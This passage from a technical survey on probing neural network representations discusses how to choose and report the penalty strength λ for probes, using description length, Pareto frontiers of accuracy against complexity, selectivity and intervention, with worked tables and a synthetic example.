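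Across ten probe architectures, the code was always shorter for the real tags than for the random ones, although accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the random tags in eight cases. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy changed with the random seed, but their ranking by code length did not. The code lengths themselves were less stable. For the random tags at layer 0, the online code ranged from 275,000 to 438,000 bits. These tests varied the size of the probe rather than λ, so they don't show that code length is insensitive to the penalty.

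Researchers can choose λ by computing the whole online code for each candidate value and taking the value that gives the shortest code. Telling the receiver which of 100 values to use adds fewer than 7 bits. Because most of the probes in the sequence are trained on only a small part of the data, this method will often favour a stronger penalty than validation on the full dataset would.

Dataset size can also change which representation looks best. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, computed online codes for the same ELMo task with different amounts of data. Layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 examples but the longest with 474,838, where layer 1 had the shortest. They propose fixing a target loss and counting how many examples a probe needs to reach it. For a loss of 0.1, layer 1 needed about 238,000 examples,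 layer 2 about 475,000, and layer 0 more than they had. With only 461 examples, no layer reaches the target, so this method doesn't pick a best one. Researchers still have to choose the target, and the probe's penalty still affects the count.

Description length, like the evidence, depends on the prior. If β is the exact posterior distribution, the variational code length equals the negative log evidence, so the two criteria give the same λ. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) points out that a researcher could adjust the prior to favour a preferred probe.

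### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* recommends showing the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity instead of choosing one point on it. Each value of λ gives a probe with its own accuracy and complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. One representation is clearly better than another if its frontier is more accurate at every level of complexity.

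According to the paper, neither end of the frontier between accuracy and simplicity is a good basis for comparing representations. Judging them by the most accurate probes amounts to measuring Shannon information, all of which is already in the text. With the simplest probes, the best representation is often a separate code for each word, because a word's identity is usually enough to guess its part of speech. Giving each word its most common tag is correct for 86 per cent of English words.

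For linear probes with many possible labels, the paper measures complexity by the rank of the weight matrix, which is its number of nonzero singular values, and by its nuclear norm, which is the sum of those values. These are the matrix counterparts of L0 and L1. The paper compares whole frontiers by computing the area under each one, up to a maximum complexity. The table gives these areas for part-of-speech tagging.

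| Language | BERT, nuclear norm | fastText, nuclear norm | BERT, rank | fastText, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Finnish | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Turkish | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

In Basque and Finnish, which representation looks better depends on the complexity measure. Activation scale may be part of the reason, because it affects the nuclear norm but not the rank. The area also depends on the researchers' cutoff for the complexity axis, which they set at 400 for the nuclear norm.

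For a yes-or-no property, the weight matrix has a single row, so its rank is 1 and its nuclear norm is the L2 norm of the weight vector. The number of neurons the probe uses, $k$, is a more useful measure here. Gurnee and colleagues' curves of F1 against $k$ are frontiers of this kind.

### Different criteria, different λ

Selectivity and intervention can also guide the choice of penalty strength, and an artificial example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose a text has 1,000 equally common words, new text uses the same words, and the activations depend only on the word. One principal component has variance 1 and explains 64 per cent of a property's variance, and it is the only component the network uses. A second has variance 0.01 and explains another 9 per cent. Another 400 components, also with variance 0.01, are unrelated to the property but help to identify words.

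The table shows results for ridge probes trained with an averaged loss. The control probes use the same λ but are trained to predict a random number assigned to each word. Swapping two examples' values along the probe's direction can transfer some of their difference along the loud component, and the last column shows the average fraction transferred.

| λ | Variance explained, real | Variance explained, control | Selectivity | Difference carried over |
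|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 40% | 33 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 71% | 30% | 41 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 7% | 58 | 88% |
| 1 | 48% | 1% | 47 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.1% | 11 | 99.8% |

The probe predicts best on new text with no penalty, is most selective at λ = 0.1, and works best for intervention at λ = 10. All three choices are valid, because the quiet component improves prediction but does not help control the network, and the word components help only with the control task.

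The choice of score also matters. If we multiply each probe's predictions by the best constant before scoring them, shrinkage no longer lowers the score of a strongly penalised probe. At λ = 10, the real probe then explains 64 per cent of the variance and the control probe 3 per cent, and selectivity also favours that value.

Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by intervention. This method suits claims about which direction a network uses, provided researchers know what output the intervention should produce. Validation loss is a more direct test of whether a property is decodable, and description length is a more direct test of whether it is easy to learn from few examples.

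### What to report

A value of λ is hard to interpret without the formula it appears in. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* gives its full objective, an averaged logistic loss plus α times the sum of squared weights, and reports that α was tuned on development data. Gao and colleagues put λ/2 in front of the same sum, so the same value gives half the penalty. Readers also need the number of examples, the scale of the activations, and the search range to check whether a trend across layers comes from a penalty that weakens with depth, or whether the chosen λ lies at the edge of the range. *World Properties without World Models* gives its range as 0.01 to 1,000, extended to 100,000 for transformer activations.

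Plotting results across the full range of λ or $k$ shows whether a conclusion holds at only one setting. For example, Biloš and colleagues found a jump in accuracy between two layers at every penalty they tried. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) plots performance against both L1 strength and the number of training examples, on a scale where lower values mean a stronger penalty. For claims about neurons or directions, researchers should also plot the number of nonzero weights and the angle between probes at neighbouring values of λ, because both can change while accuracy stays the same.

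Repeating the fit shows which neurons and directions depend on one sample or seed. Each repeat should include choosing λ again, as in Gao and colleagues' stability test, because tuning can also add variation.

Choosing a setting on the same data used for the final score inflates that score. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), which tests whether probes and models can locate changes to a model's activations, avoids this by choosing settings on two seeds, scoring them on a third, and rotating the seeds. The same procedure would work for λ. The paper also discloses that it chose the fixed setting for its main analysis after seeing the full results. At that setting, the probe scored 83.1 per cent and a probe with shuffled labels scored 12.0 per cent. A control with the same penalty shows how much of its score the probe could have reached without the property.

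Finally, researchers should name the coordinates in which they penalised, ranked or compared the weights: raw neurons, standardised neurons, principal components or SAE latents. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a short list of neurons reflects the network or the choice of axes. Standardising also changes the angles between directions. In Gao and colleagues' stability comparison, most methods' directions were in the original coordinates, but those of one nonlinear method, xRFM, stayed in standardised ones, so some of the difference in stability between xRFM and the other methods may come from the coordinates.
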